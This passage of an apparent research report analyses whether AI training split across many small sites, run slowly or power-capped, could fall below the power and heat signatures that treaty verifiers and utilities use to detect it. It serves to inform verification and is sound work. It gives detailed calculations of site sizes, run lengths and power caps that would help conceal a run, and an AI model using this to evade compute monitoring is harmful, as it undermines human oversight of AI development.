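# Power and heat signatures of AI training split across many small sites

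## What a verifier looks for and how splitting a run changes it

During training, specialized chips adjust an AI model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, by repeated calculation over a large body of data. Developers measure the total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. They often express the size of a computing cluster in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

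Nearly all the electricity used for this arithmetic becomes heat. A chip computes by moving electric charge on and off billions of tiny switches, and the resistance of its circuits turns the energy of the moving charge into heat. The signals that carry the results out of the building take a negligible amount of energy with them. A building's heat output is therefore nearly equal to its power draw, and the building has to release that heat to the outside air or to water, a process engineers call heat rejection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the same figure for both power and heat, about 10 megawatts (MW) for a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

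A signature is a physical trace, such as power draw or heat, that an outside observer can measure. The signature of a large training run at a single site is hard to miss. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the largest runs of the time at well above 100 MW, the demand of about 80,000 households, and cited projections of 5 GW or more by 2030. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the physical detectability of frontier training runs as the founding premise of compute governance, the regulation of AI through its computing hardware. It warns that this detectability could erode within a decade if developers keep getting better at dividing a run among separate facilities. Dividing a run spreads its heat across many sites without eliminating it, and each site looks more like an ordinary building.

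### Who can observe a site, and with whose help

A grid operator runs a region's high-voltage network and balances supply and demand. It measures flows at substations and has to plan for very large customers individually, but it sees a small customer's use only as part of the neighborhood total. The local utility delivers electricity to individual buildings and bills for it, so it has a meter reading even for a corner shop.

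An outsider needs the utility's cooperation to get those records, so Koopmanschap and Barten classify power monitoring as a method that requires cooperation. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, count energy monitoring among the methods a nation can use alone, because it might obtain grid data through espionage or place its own measuring devices. Much of the disagreement depends on who is monitoring, because a government can order only the utilities on its own territory to hand over their records. Wasil and colleagues also warn that an energy total converts only roughly into FLOP, so coarse measurements may reveal large violations but miss small ones.

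Analysts can use satellites to observe a site without anyone's permission. Visible-light images show buildings, cooling machinery, substations and power lines, and thermal infrared images record the heat that surfaces radiate. Wasil and colleagues call infrared particularly promising because the heat of computing hardware is difficult to mask, though their claim is about large facilities. Aircraft can resolve details of a few centimeters and view a building from the side, but they need access to the airspace, which a state hiding a site can refuse.

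The treaty verifier is a state or an international body that checks whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. No such agreement on AI training exists. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for what a state can learn from outside, and its definition expressly includes thermal imagery. A treaty would also give the verifier access to registers of declared clusters, interviews with staff, and short-notice inspections of suspicious-looking sites.

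In Scher and colleagues' account, domestic authorities search their own territory using sales records, mandatory reporting and police powers. Foreign parties then have to check, with fewer tools, that those authorities were neither careless nor dishonest. Remote images matter more to foreign parties because they may have little other evidence that doesn't come through the other government. Even so, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that satellite and infrared images will help most when inspectors can follow them up on the ground.

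### Detection and identification

Detection means noticing that something is at a place, such as a heavy electrical load or a warm roof. Identification, which usually takes much more evidence, means establishing that the source is AI computing and not some other activity.

A site as large as an aluminum smelter is easy to detect from orbit, but confirming that it isn't a data center takes a visit. Scher and colleagues point out that smelters and desalination plants need about as much power as large data centers, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed them. They suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to make sure that nobody has secretly converted one into a data center. Inspectors inside the building would have little doubt, because racks of servers are easy to recognize.

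A verifier looking for smaller sites has more candidates to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten list several kinds of customer that draw steady power day and night as a data center does, including cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and businesses with a lot of refrigeration. Even a building that is a data center may hold ordinary servers that host websites.

Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a regulator who has found one small cluster may still be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training operation. A power or heat measurement at one site doesn't show which other sites are working with it. Physical signatures can at best establish that a building houses AI computing, so investigators would have to link the buildings by other means.

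### Why a run no longer needs one building

In conventional large-scale training, developers place copies of the model on many groups of chips and give each group a different share of the data. At every step, each group calculates a correction to the parameters, and all the groups must average their corrections before any can continue. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days over consumer connections of 60 megabits per second, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Developers therefore put the chips in one place and join them with very fast cables.

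Low-communication training relaxes this requirement. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each site trains alone for *H* steps before the sites compare results. If all *M* sites start from the parameters θ and site *m* reaches θₘ, the shared correction is the average movement, (1/*M*) × Σ(θ − θₘ). An optimizer applies this correction to the common model, and the next round begins. Total traffic falls by a factor of *H*, which can often be as high as 500, according to Kryś and colleagues.

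In the original method, the sites still had to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) removed that constraint too, so a slow or broken site no longer holds up the others. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports a simulation with eight data centers in which the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. In real training runs, the average benchmark score was 64.1%, against 64.4% for the conventional method, and the Google team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet links and that is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size.

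Splitting a training run does not reduce the arithmetic a model needs, as Kryś and colleagues stress, and tends to increase it. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives six times as much FLOP for the same result. Other things being equal, a split run therefore uses more electricity and gives off more heat in total than a concentrated one.

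How far the method will scale is less certain. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade, mainly because it doubted that volunteers and start-ups could gather enough chips. That reason does not apply to a company or state that already owns the chips. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "distributed" for training in several places under one coordinator, and "decentralized" for community projects without one. Companies already do distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data center, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5.

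### The thresholds that make site size matter

Whether anybody needs to find a small site depends on what the rules regulate. Two laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, set thresholds based on the FLOP used in a training run. Several proposals would also limit the hardware that may operate without oversight. One is the MIRI draft. Koopmanschap and Barten collect the figures from three others, published in 2025 by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The table converts limits on processing speed into H100-equivalents at 989 trillion operations per second each, as Scher and colleagues do.

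| Rule | Status | Thresholds and what follows above them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP: safety evaluation and adversarial testing |
| California SB 53 | Law | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP: transparency and incident reporting |
| US Executive Order 14110 | In effect October 2023 to January 2025 | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences): report to the government |
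| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Run of 10²² FLOP: monitoring; 10²⁴ FLOP: ban. Cluster of 16 H100-equivalents: registration and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP: ban |
| Miotti and colleagues | Proposal | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP: license; 10²⁷ FLOP: ban. Hardware of about 100 H100-equivalents: license; about 10,000: ban |
| Aguirre | Proposal | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP: license; 10²⁷ FLOP: ban. Hardware of about 1,000 H100-equivalents: license; about 100,000: ban |

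The two laws apply wherever the computation takes place, so splitting a run across a hundred buildings doesn't exempt a developer. Under these laws, site size matters only for enforcement, when a regulator suspects an unreported run. Under the proposals with a hardware limit, whether a facility must be declared depends on its size.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not cross the threshold by accident. On optimistic assumptions, such a cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would start, and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A single exempt cluster is therefore too slow to be of much use to a violator. Several together could be more useful, so the draft treats chips in separate buildings as one cluster if they work on a task together. An inspector, however, would find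 a set of small facilities, each of which looks exempt.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges this point and reports an amendment under which a cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would force a secret run onto five times as many sites and nearly double its cost. More sites mean more technicians who might talk and more places to inspect. But each site would hold fewer chips, and so would probably draw less power and give off less heat, which makes the tighter rule harder to enforce by physical signature alone. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar drawback to lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, since tracking chips would become more difficult and more intrusive.

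Some researchers prefer verification methods that don't depend on finding buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips from the factory, partly because distributed training lets many data centers act as one. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whistleblowers and chain-of-custody checks should also keep working when a run is spread over small clusters. These methods can still miss chips that changed hands before tracking began.

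### The question in precise form

Negotiators pick the regulator's monitoring threshold, which ranges from 16 to about 1,000 H100-equivalents in the proposals above, but the detection limits of a meter or a thermal camera depend on physics and on what else is nearby. So it cannot be true in general that, as Rahman states, a frontier-scale cluster split into pieces below the threshold would be undetectable by thermal and electrical means. The claim may hold at a threshold of 16 but not 1,000, or for monitoring by satellite but not by a utility.

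A verifier needs to establish two sizes for each kind of observation: the smallest site the observer would notice, and the smallest the observer could recognize as AI computing. The second is at least as large as the first and may be far larger. The range in dispute starts at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, where both Scher and colleagues and Koopmanschap and Barten still expect satellites to be useful, and runs down through 1,000 and 100 to 16. Neither size means much without a false-alarm rate, because an analyst could flag every data center in a city by flagging every warm roof, and still not know which roofs belonged to data centers.

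## From training compute to the electricity drawn at each site

The power each site draws in a split run depends on the amount of computation, the efficiency of the computers, the length of the run and the number of sites. A short formula connects these quantities, and most of the uncertainty is in its inputs.

### The formula

The calculation begins with how much computation a joule of electricity buys. A joule is one watt for one second. A chip has a peak speed *R*, in FLOP per second, but in training it reaches only a fraction *u* of that speed, its utilization, because it spends part of the time waiting for data. If the chip and its share of the server draw *p* watts, the useful FLOP per joule are

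*F* = *u* × *R* / *p*

A run with training compute *C* needs *C* / *F* joules at the computers. The building also needs electricity for cooling and loses some in its power equipment. Facility overhead *k*, also called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is total site power divided by the power of the computers, so the total energy is

*E* = *k* × *C* / *F*

Dividing by the run time *T* gives the average total power. If *N* equal sites share the run, each one draws

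*P* = *E* / (*T* × *N*)

The number of sites enters the calculation only in this last step. If a hundred sites train as efficiently as one, they use the same total energy, and each draws a hundredth of the power. Similarly, a run that lasts twice as long needs half the power.

Utilization and overhead both vary widely. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts utilization in past training runs at 17% to 55%. Epoch AI also estimates that the 96 large AI data centers it tracks need 1.2 to 1.5 times the power of their computers alone. *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives a power breakdown for a typical data center that implies an overhead of 1.5 to 1.6. In the newer liquid-cooled designs it mentions, computing equipment takes more than 90% of the power, so the overhead is about 1.1 or less.

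### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, using H100s at 40% utilization for 100 days. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so each chip does about 396 trillion useful FLOP per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip does 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the run needs about 29,000 chips.

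Each chip draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts (kW), overhead included, so all the chips together draw about 45 MW. Split across ten sites, each site would have 2,900 chips and draw 4.5 MW. With a hundred sites, each would draw 450 kW, and with a thousand, each would have 29 chips and draw 45 kW. In every case the run uses about 105 gigawatt-hours (GWh), a little more than four days of Seattle's electricity at the rate given in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

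The figure of 1.5 kW is about twice the H100's rated power of 700 watts because it includes the power used by the rest of the site. For chips of this generation, Epoch AI doubles the chip's power to cover the rest of the server, adds 10% for other computing equipment and multiplies by an overhead of 1.35, which gives 2.1 kW. A site has to install that much capacity, but Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically average 60–80% of capacity, or between 1.2 and 1.7 kW per chip.

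Estimates for a real facility fall in the same range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the power demand of xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, at about 300 MW in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 200,000 H100-equivalents at about that time, which works out to about 1.5 kW each.

Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, provides a check on the whole calculation. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh, or 1.26 kW per chip. The worked example's assumptions would give roughly 530 GWh for the same compute. This is too high by a factor of 1.7, partly because the example assumes more power per chip and partly because Grok 4's chips apparently did more useful work per second. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would draw about 26 MW at Grok 4's efficiency, and more than 100 MW at 17% utilization, the lowest in Epoch AI's range. So 45 MW is a reasonable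 middle figure, but a verifier should allow for an error of about a factor of two in either direction.

### The same run on newer chips

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Epoch AI assumes the rack has a peak speed of 360 quadrillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic and a rated power of 132 kW. Other equipment and facility overhead raise the power to 196 kW per rack.

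According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, as in the H100 example, a rack would therefore peak at about 180 quadrillion FLOP per second, roughly half its 8-bit peak. At 40% utilization, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would need 161 racks, or about 11,600 chips, with a power capacity of 32 MW. H100s, at 2.1 kW each, would need 61 MW. The newer hardware cuts the required capacity by nearly half, to 3.2 MW at each of 10 sites or 320 kW at each of 100.

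The run would need only 16 MW if it used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization. Rules that count FLOP but ignore precision therefore cover runs with quite different power and heat signatures.

The run needs only 161 racks, so a thousand sites could not each have a complete one. Any site that uses this machine needs a supply of at least about 200 kW, enough for one rack and its cooling.

The power needed for a training run of fixed size falls as chips improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that computing performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year in large AI clusters. If that continued, the 45 MW run would need about 10 MW after five years. A regulator that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP would then have to find sites that draw less than a quarter as much power.

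### How large current runs are

The compute used in the largest training runs is still growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, much faster than chips are improving. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and nearly 10²⁷ for its GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. Under the assumptions of the H100 example, a run of GPT-4's size would draw about 9 MW today, or 90 kW at each of 100 sites.

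Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. The Japanese blogger 今泉 (2026), in *AGI一歩手前のAstraは1,400本のラックスケールシステムGB200 NVL72でトレーニング*, quotes the post and converts the number to 1,400 racks. This is consistent with a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which 1,400 racks working in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization would complete in about 77 days. At 196 kW per rack, the cluster would need about 270 MW. Split evenly, that is 2.7 MW per site across 100 sites, or 270 kW per site across 1,000.

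Capable models can also come from much smaller runs. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that some of these models advanced the frontier. The 45 MW example is therefore larger than many current runs at a leading company.

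*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because computers outside the monitoring system might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov added that McCandlish had said only "most" models, and suggested that Claude Fable 5.0, one of the company's strongest, might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of that size would need about 95 MW on GB200 racks using 16-bit arithmetic.

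How much power a verifier has to look for depends on which training runs they want to detect. For the very largest runs, it is hundreds of megawatts in total, however the developer divides the load among sites. A verifier who wants to stop anyone from reproducing last year's frontier model has to look for tens of megawatts or less, and that total shrinks further as developers learn to get the same result with less computation.

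### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

The most detailed public plan for a very large split run is Epoch AI's design for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 50 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. At the current growth rate, frontier runs would reach that size in early 2029. The design uses about 51,000 GB200 racks, or 3.7 million chips, at 30% utilization for about 100 days. The racks need 10 GW in total.

Epoch AI proposes 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas-fired power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer ring of optical fiber would connect them. Unlike in low-communication training, all sites would exchange their corrections after every step, about once every five seconds. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of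 building the data centers.

The smallest site in this design, at 300 MW, would have about 1,530 racks and be as large as the whole of Colossus in early 2025. If a developer could divide the same run equally among 100 sites, each would need 100 MW. With 1,000 sites, each would need 10 MW, and reducing that to 100 kW would take 100,000 sites.

Epoch AI doubts that a company would want to go that far. Using more than 1,000 sites would require other ways of handling bandwidth, delays and the cost of switches, and "very small datacenters offer little advantage — except perhaps for concealing them". It expects companies to build the largest sites they can find power for and to link several only when one is not enough. Commercial pressure therefore favors sites of hundreds of megawatts, which a verifier can find easily. A developer that split a frontier run into sites of 1 MW or less would probably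 have a non-commercial reason.

### What splitting costs in energy

So far the calculation has used the same efficiency for a split run as for a single-site run. If splitting reduces training efficiency to a fraction *e* of the single-site value, the total energy rises from *E* to *E* / *e*, so it doubles when *e* is 0.5. These losses have two main causes.

One source of extra energy use is that chips wait while the sites exchange data. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet, the participants computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7, according to Epoch AI. If the chips had drawn full power while they waited, the run would have used 18% more energy than it would have without the pauses. The actual increase was smaller because idle chips draw less power than busy ones, and newer methods exchange much of the data while the chips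 are computing. In the 10 GW design, waiting would add at most 5% to the run time.

The other cause is the extra computation DiLoCo needs to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI's factors of 1.5 for eight sites and 6 for 10,000 sites both fit a rule in which the required FLOP grow as *N* to the power 0.195. The table applies this rule to the 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s, still lasting 100 days.

| Sites | Power per site, no loss | Factor on FLOP and energy | Total power with loss | Power per site with loss |
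|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 MW | 1 | 45 MW | 45 MW |
| 10 | 4.5 MW | 1.6 | 71 MW | 7.1 MW |
| 100 | 450 kW | 2.5 | 110 MW | 1.1 MW |
| 1,000 | 45 kW | 3.8 | 170 MW | 170 kW |
| 10,000 | 4.5 kW | 6 | 270 MW | 27 kW |

On these figures, if the run were split among 100 sites, each would draw 1.1 MW instead of 450 kW. Cutting each site's power by a factor of ten would require about 17 times as many sites. The additional chips would also be expensive, since a run across 1,000 sites would need about 110,000 H100s instead of 29,000.

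This penalty is uncertain, because the rule extrapolates a result for eight sites over three more orders of magnitude. Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo found almost no loss in benchmark scores, so better methods may bring it close to zero. A verifier who needs to be confident of finding the sites should therefore use the column without losses, which gives the smallest signature at each site.

The larger total is of limited help because nobody observes it directly, and measuring it would require knowing which sites to add up. Epoch AI puts the capacity of the US power system at around 500 GW. A split run of 45 MW would be less than 0.01% of that, and even 170 MW would be too small to notice in the national figures. Only the 10 GW design, at 2%, would be large enough to stand out.

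### Four site sizes

The following table lists four sizes of site. Satellites may still help to find the largest. The smallest draws about 25 kW, which an inspector could mistake for a restaurant's load, and corresponds to the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unregistered. In each row, the lower number of H100-equivalents assumes H100s at 1.5 kW each, and the higher number assumes the efficiency of a GB200 rack, which provides about 182 H100-equivalents for 196 kW. That is about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent, close to Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000.

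The household numbers use the ratio in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 300 MW for 250,000 households, or 1.2 kW per household. The buildings are only rough matches by average demand, because two hospitals or two supermarkets can differ severalfold. The last two columns give the number of sites a run would need if splitting it added no overhead.

| Site power | H100-equivalents | Similar demand | Sites for the 45 MW run | Sites for the 10 GW design |
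|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 6,700–9,300 | Large factory or university campus; 8,300 households | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1 MW | 670–930 | Mid-sized hospital; 830 households | 45 | 10,000 |
| 100 kW | 67–93 | Small supermarket; 83 households | 450 | 100,000 |
| About 25 kW | 17–23 | Restaurant; 21 households | 1,800 | 400,000 |

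## How a longer, slower run lowers the draw

If a training run needs a fixed amount of energy, its average power is inversely proportional to its length. The 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s would draw about 6 MW if it took two years, instead of 45 MW over 100 days. Split across 100 sites, 6 MW is 60 kW per site, which is less than a small supermarket uses.

A slower run can also use fewer sites. A two-year run needs about 4,000 H100s instead of 29,000. The MIRI draft would leave groups of up to 16 chips unregistered. With 16 chips at each site, the two-year run would need about 250 sites instead of about 1,800. A verifier who assumes that every run lasts about three months would overestimate either the size of the sites or their number.

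A developer can slow a run by using fewer chips at full speed, or by using the same chips at lower power. Using fewer chips lowers the draw much further.

### Fewer chips

A chip at full speed uses the same energy per operation whether the run lasts a month or a year. Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (*Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, 2025) trained an image-recognition network on 1 to 256 chips and found that energy use was roughly proportional to total chip-hours. One chip used 17.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to do all the work, and 256 chips used 20.3 kWh in total because sharing the work introduced some inefficiency.

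The saving disappears if the servers are partly empty. When a training run used only one chip in a server built for four, the server's ordinary processors ran much longer and used 18.9 kWh, compared with 6.7 kWh when the run used all four chips. These runs were tiny, but they support the assumption that a slower run on full servers needs about the same energy as a faster one. Epoch AI notes that developers can also use extra time to make up for the efficiency they lose by splitting a run.

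### The same chips at lower power

An operator can limit a chip's wattage with a power cap or lower its clock frequency, the number of cycles it completes per second. Switching power is roughly proportional to *V*² × *f*, where *V* is the voltage and *f* the frequency. Halving the frequency alone halves both this power and the speed, so the energy per operation stays the same. But a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage, which reduces the energy per operation until the voltage reaches its minimum.

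A chip also draws static power whenever it is on, even when idle. *Kareus* (Wu, Chung and Chowdhury, 2026) measured this on 16 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, while the chips trained a small language model. Static power was about 60 watts per chip and accounted for a fifth of the chips' energy use. If the chips took ten times as long to do the same work, their static energy alone would be twice the original total.

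Every chip therefore has a most efficient speed. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, describe a chip's power above a transition frequency *f*ₜ as

*W*(*f*) = *W*₀ + *a*₁*f* + *a*₂(*f* − *f*ₜ)²

Here *W*₀ is the baseline power, *a*₁ sets the part that rises in proportion to frequency, and *a*₂ sets the steeper rise at high frequencies. If speed is proportional to frequency, work per joule is proportional to *f* / *W*(*f*). This ratio peaks at a frequency of √(*f*ₜ² + *W*₀/*a*₂), which Afzal and colleagues approximate as √(*W*₀/*a*₂). Below that frequency, each operation uses more energy because the GPU draws its baseline power for longer. The formula fitted their measurements on A100s, H100s and H200s to within about 2%, but those measurements came from molecular simulations and a stress test, not AI training.

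*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) tested power caps on four H100s, each rated at 700 watts, as they trained a language model with 8 billion parameters. The chips kept 82% of their full speed with a cap of 400 watts, but only 32% with a cap of 200 watts. If they drew all the power the caps allowed, each unit of training took 30% less chip energy at 400 watts than at 700, but only 11% less at 200.

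Memory explains part of the collapse at 200 watts. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's memory runs at the same frequency regardless of the power cap and can draw up to 120 watts, which leaves little power for arithmetic. The H200's faster memory can draw up to 220 watts. In a memory-heavy test, the H200 drew about 250 watts despite a 200-watt cap.

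The cap also applies only to the chip. Of the 1.5 kW per H100 in the worked example, about 700 watts go to the chip, 410 to the rest of the computing equipment and, assuming a facility overhead ratio of 1.35, 390 to cooling and electrical losses. The table applies the measured speeds to the 10²⁶ FLOP run, holding the 410 watts constant and the overhead ratio at 1.35.

| How the run slows down | H100s | Run time | Total power | Energy |
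|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 29,000 | 100 days | 45 MW | 105 GWh |
| Cap of 400 watts | 29,000 | 122 days | 32 MW | 94 GWh |
| Cap of 200 watts | 29,000 | 312 days | 24 MW | 180 GWh |
| Fewer chips, no cap | 9,300 | 312 days | 14 MW | 105 GWh |

A moderate power cap saves some energy. A severe one cuts the site's power by less than half and triples the length of the run. With that much time, a developer could instead use a third of the chips and draw 14 MW. Combining a cap with fewer chips gives the lowest draw. A two-year run with a 400-watt cap would need about 4,800 chips and draw about 5.3 MW, about a tenth less than without the cap.

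These whole-site estimates are based on a test of one server, and real cooling doesn't follow the load exactly. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 chips, where cooling power rose in summer and briefly exceeded the planned level. A two-year run includes at least one summer, so its peak draw could be noticeably higher than its average.

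Meta's engineers also calculated the best cap for the whole cluster. In their simulations, lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts per chip reduced each chip's speed by 5%, and lowering it to 900 watts reduced it by 12%. A 900-watt cap is more efficient than a 1,000-watt cap for the chip alone but less efficient for the cluster, because the network and the rest of each rack draw the same power however slowly the chips work. Meta planned for 960 watts and raised the limit to 1,020 after measuring the real load. Moderate caps are therefore ordinary commercial practice, and a verifier who found one would have no reason to suspect concealment.

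### The longest run worth doing

A developer who can wait two years might do better to start later with better equipment. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into an upper limit on run length. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a deadline *D*. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate *g*H, so a run that starts at time *S* gets a total amount of computation per dollar proportional to

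e^(*g*H × *S*) × (*D* − *S*)

Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. Waiting one more day improves the hardware by a fraction *g*H (per day) and shortens the run time *T* by a fraction 1/*T*. The product is largest when these two fractions are equal, which gives a run length of *D* − *S* = 1/*g*H.

Better algorithms and larger budgets also reward waiting. They multiply the result by exponentials of their own, so their growth rates add:

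*T* = 1 / (*g*H + *g*S + *g*I)

- *g*H is the growth rate of hardware performance per dollar.
- *g*S is the growth rate of software efficiency, meaning how fast the computation needed for a given result falls.
- *g*I is the growth rate of spending on AI development.

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. With the values Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022 (0.28, 0.54 and 1.03), the limit was 6.5 months. With hardware progress alone, it was about 3.6 years.

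Rahman applied the formula to two situations. At current rates, hardware performance per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, software efficiency 3-fold and spending 3.5-fold:

*T* = 1 / (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) = 1 / (0.315 + 1.099 + 1.253) = 1 / 2.67 = 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months

Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, Rahman assumes that progress slows to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending:

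*T* = 1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) = 1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) = 1 / 0.493 = 2.03 years, or about 740 days

A treaty that slows AI progress thus makes long, low-power runs more worthwhile for anyone who breaks it. Most of the second total comes from software. If the treaty stopped software progress and the other two rates stayed the same, the limit would rise to 11 years, and the 10²⁶ FLOP run would need only about 1 MW in total, provided the chips lasted. The treaty is meant to stop progress in both algorithms and hardware, but Rahman used the higher rates because a partial slowdown seemed more realistic.

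The limit also depends on whether a developer can add chips during a run. If so, the developer doesn't need to wait for a larger budget, because new money can buy extra chips as it arrives. Epoch AI now leaves out the spending term for this reason and gets a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The next table shows what each limit would mean for the 10²⁶ FLOP run without power caps or splitting losses.

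| Run time | Basis | H100s | Total power | Power at each of 100 sites | Sites if each has 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | Worked example | 29,000 | 45 MW | 450 kW | 1,800 |
| 4.5 months | Rahman, current growth | 21,000 | 32 MW | 320 kW | 1,300 |
| 8.6 months | Epoch AI, without spending growth | 11,000 | 17 MW | 170 kW | 700 |
| 740 days | Rahman, treaty | 4,000 | 6 MW | 60 kW | 250 |

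Developers don't seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on LessWrong, compared the 2022 formula with 95 past runs. If developers were timing their runs to get the best hardware for their money, they would have used recent chips, but on average their chips had come out two and a half years before the run. The longest run, in 2019, took six months, which is consistent with almost all of the formula's limits but also with many other limits. The post also argues that developers can keep using their chips or rent them out after a run, which makes a short run on many chips cheaper than the formula implies.

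An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year on training runs to hold as long as progress continues at its recent pace.

That reasoning applies to companies in a race. A violator who wants a particular capability and has no competitor to beat could accept a run longer than the formula recommends. But a longer operation gives investigators more chances to discover it, and Rahman expects this to push some violators toward shorter runs. 740 days is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a verifier, though a longer run is physically possible.

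### How long large runs last

Commercial runs are much shorter than two years. Meta's report on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. The Epoch AI researcher says large runs often take up to 90 days.

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI studied 38 language models that were among the five largest of their time and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would reach the limit of about nine months in May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. In a reply on LessWrong, the researcher used a slower trend of about 30% a year, based on a wider set of models, under which runs would reach nine months only by the end of the decade.

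The largest training runs are getting longer, but their average power still rises about 2.7-fold a year, so they have not become easier to hide. Their compute grows fivefold a year, while run time grows 1.4-fold and performance per watt about 1.34-fold. Better chip utilization changes this only slightly, since Epoch AI found that it rose by about 10% a year in the 22 models with data.

If run time stops growing, developers will have to slow the growth of compute or use more chips at once. Epoch AI expects that some might spread training across more clusters. Without longer runs, average power would have to rise about 3.7-fold a year to keep compute growing fivefold a year.

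### Failures and obsolescence

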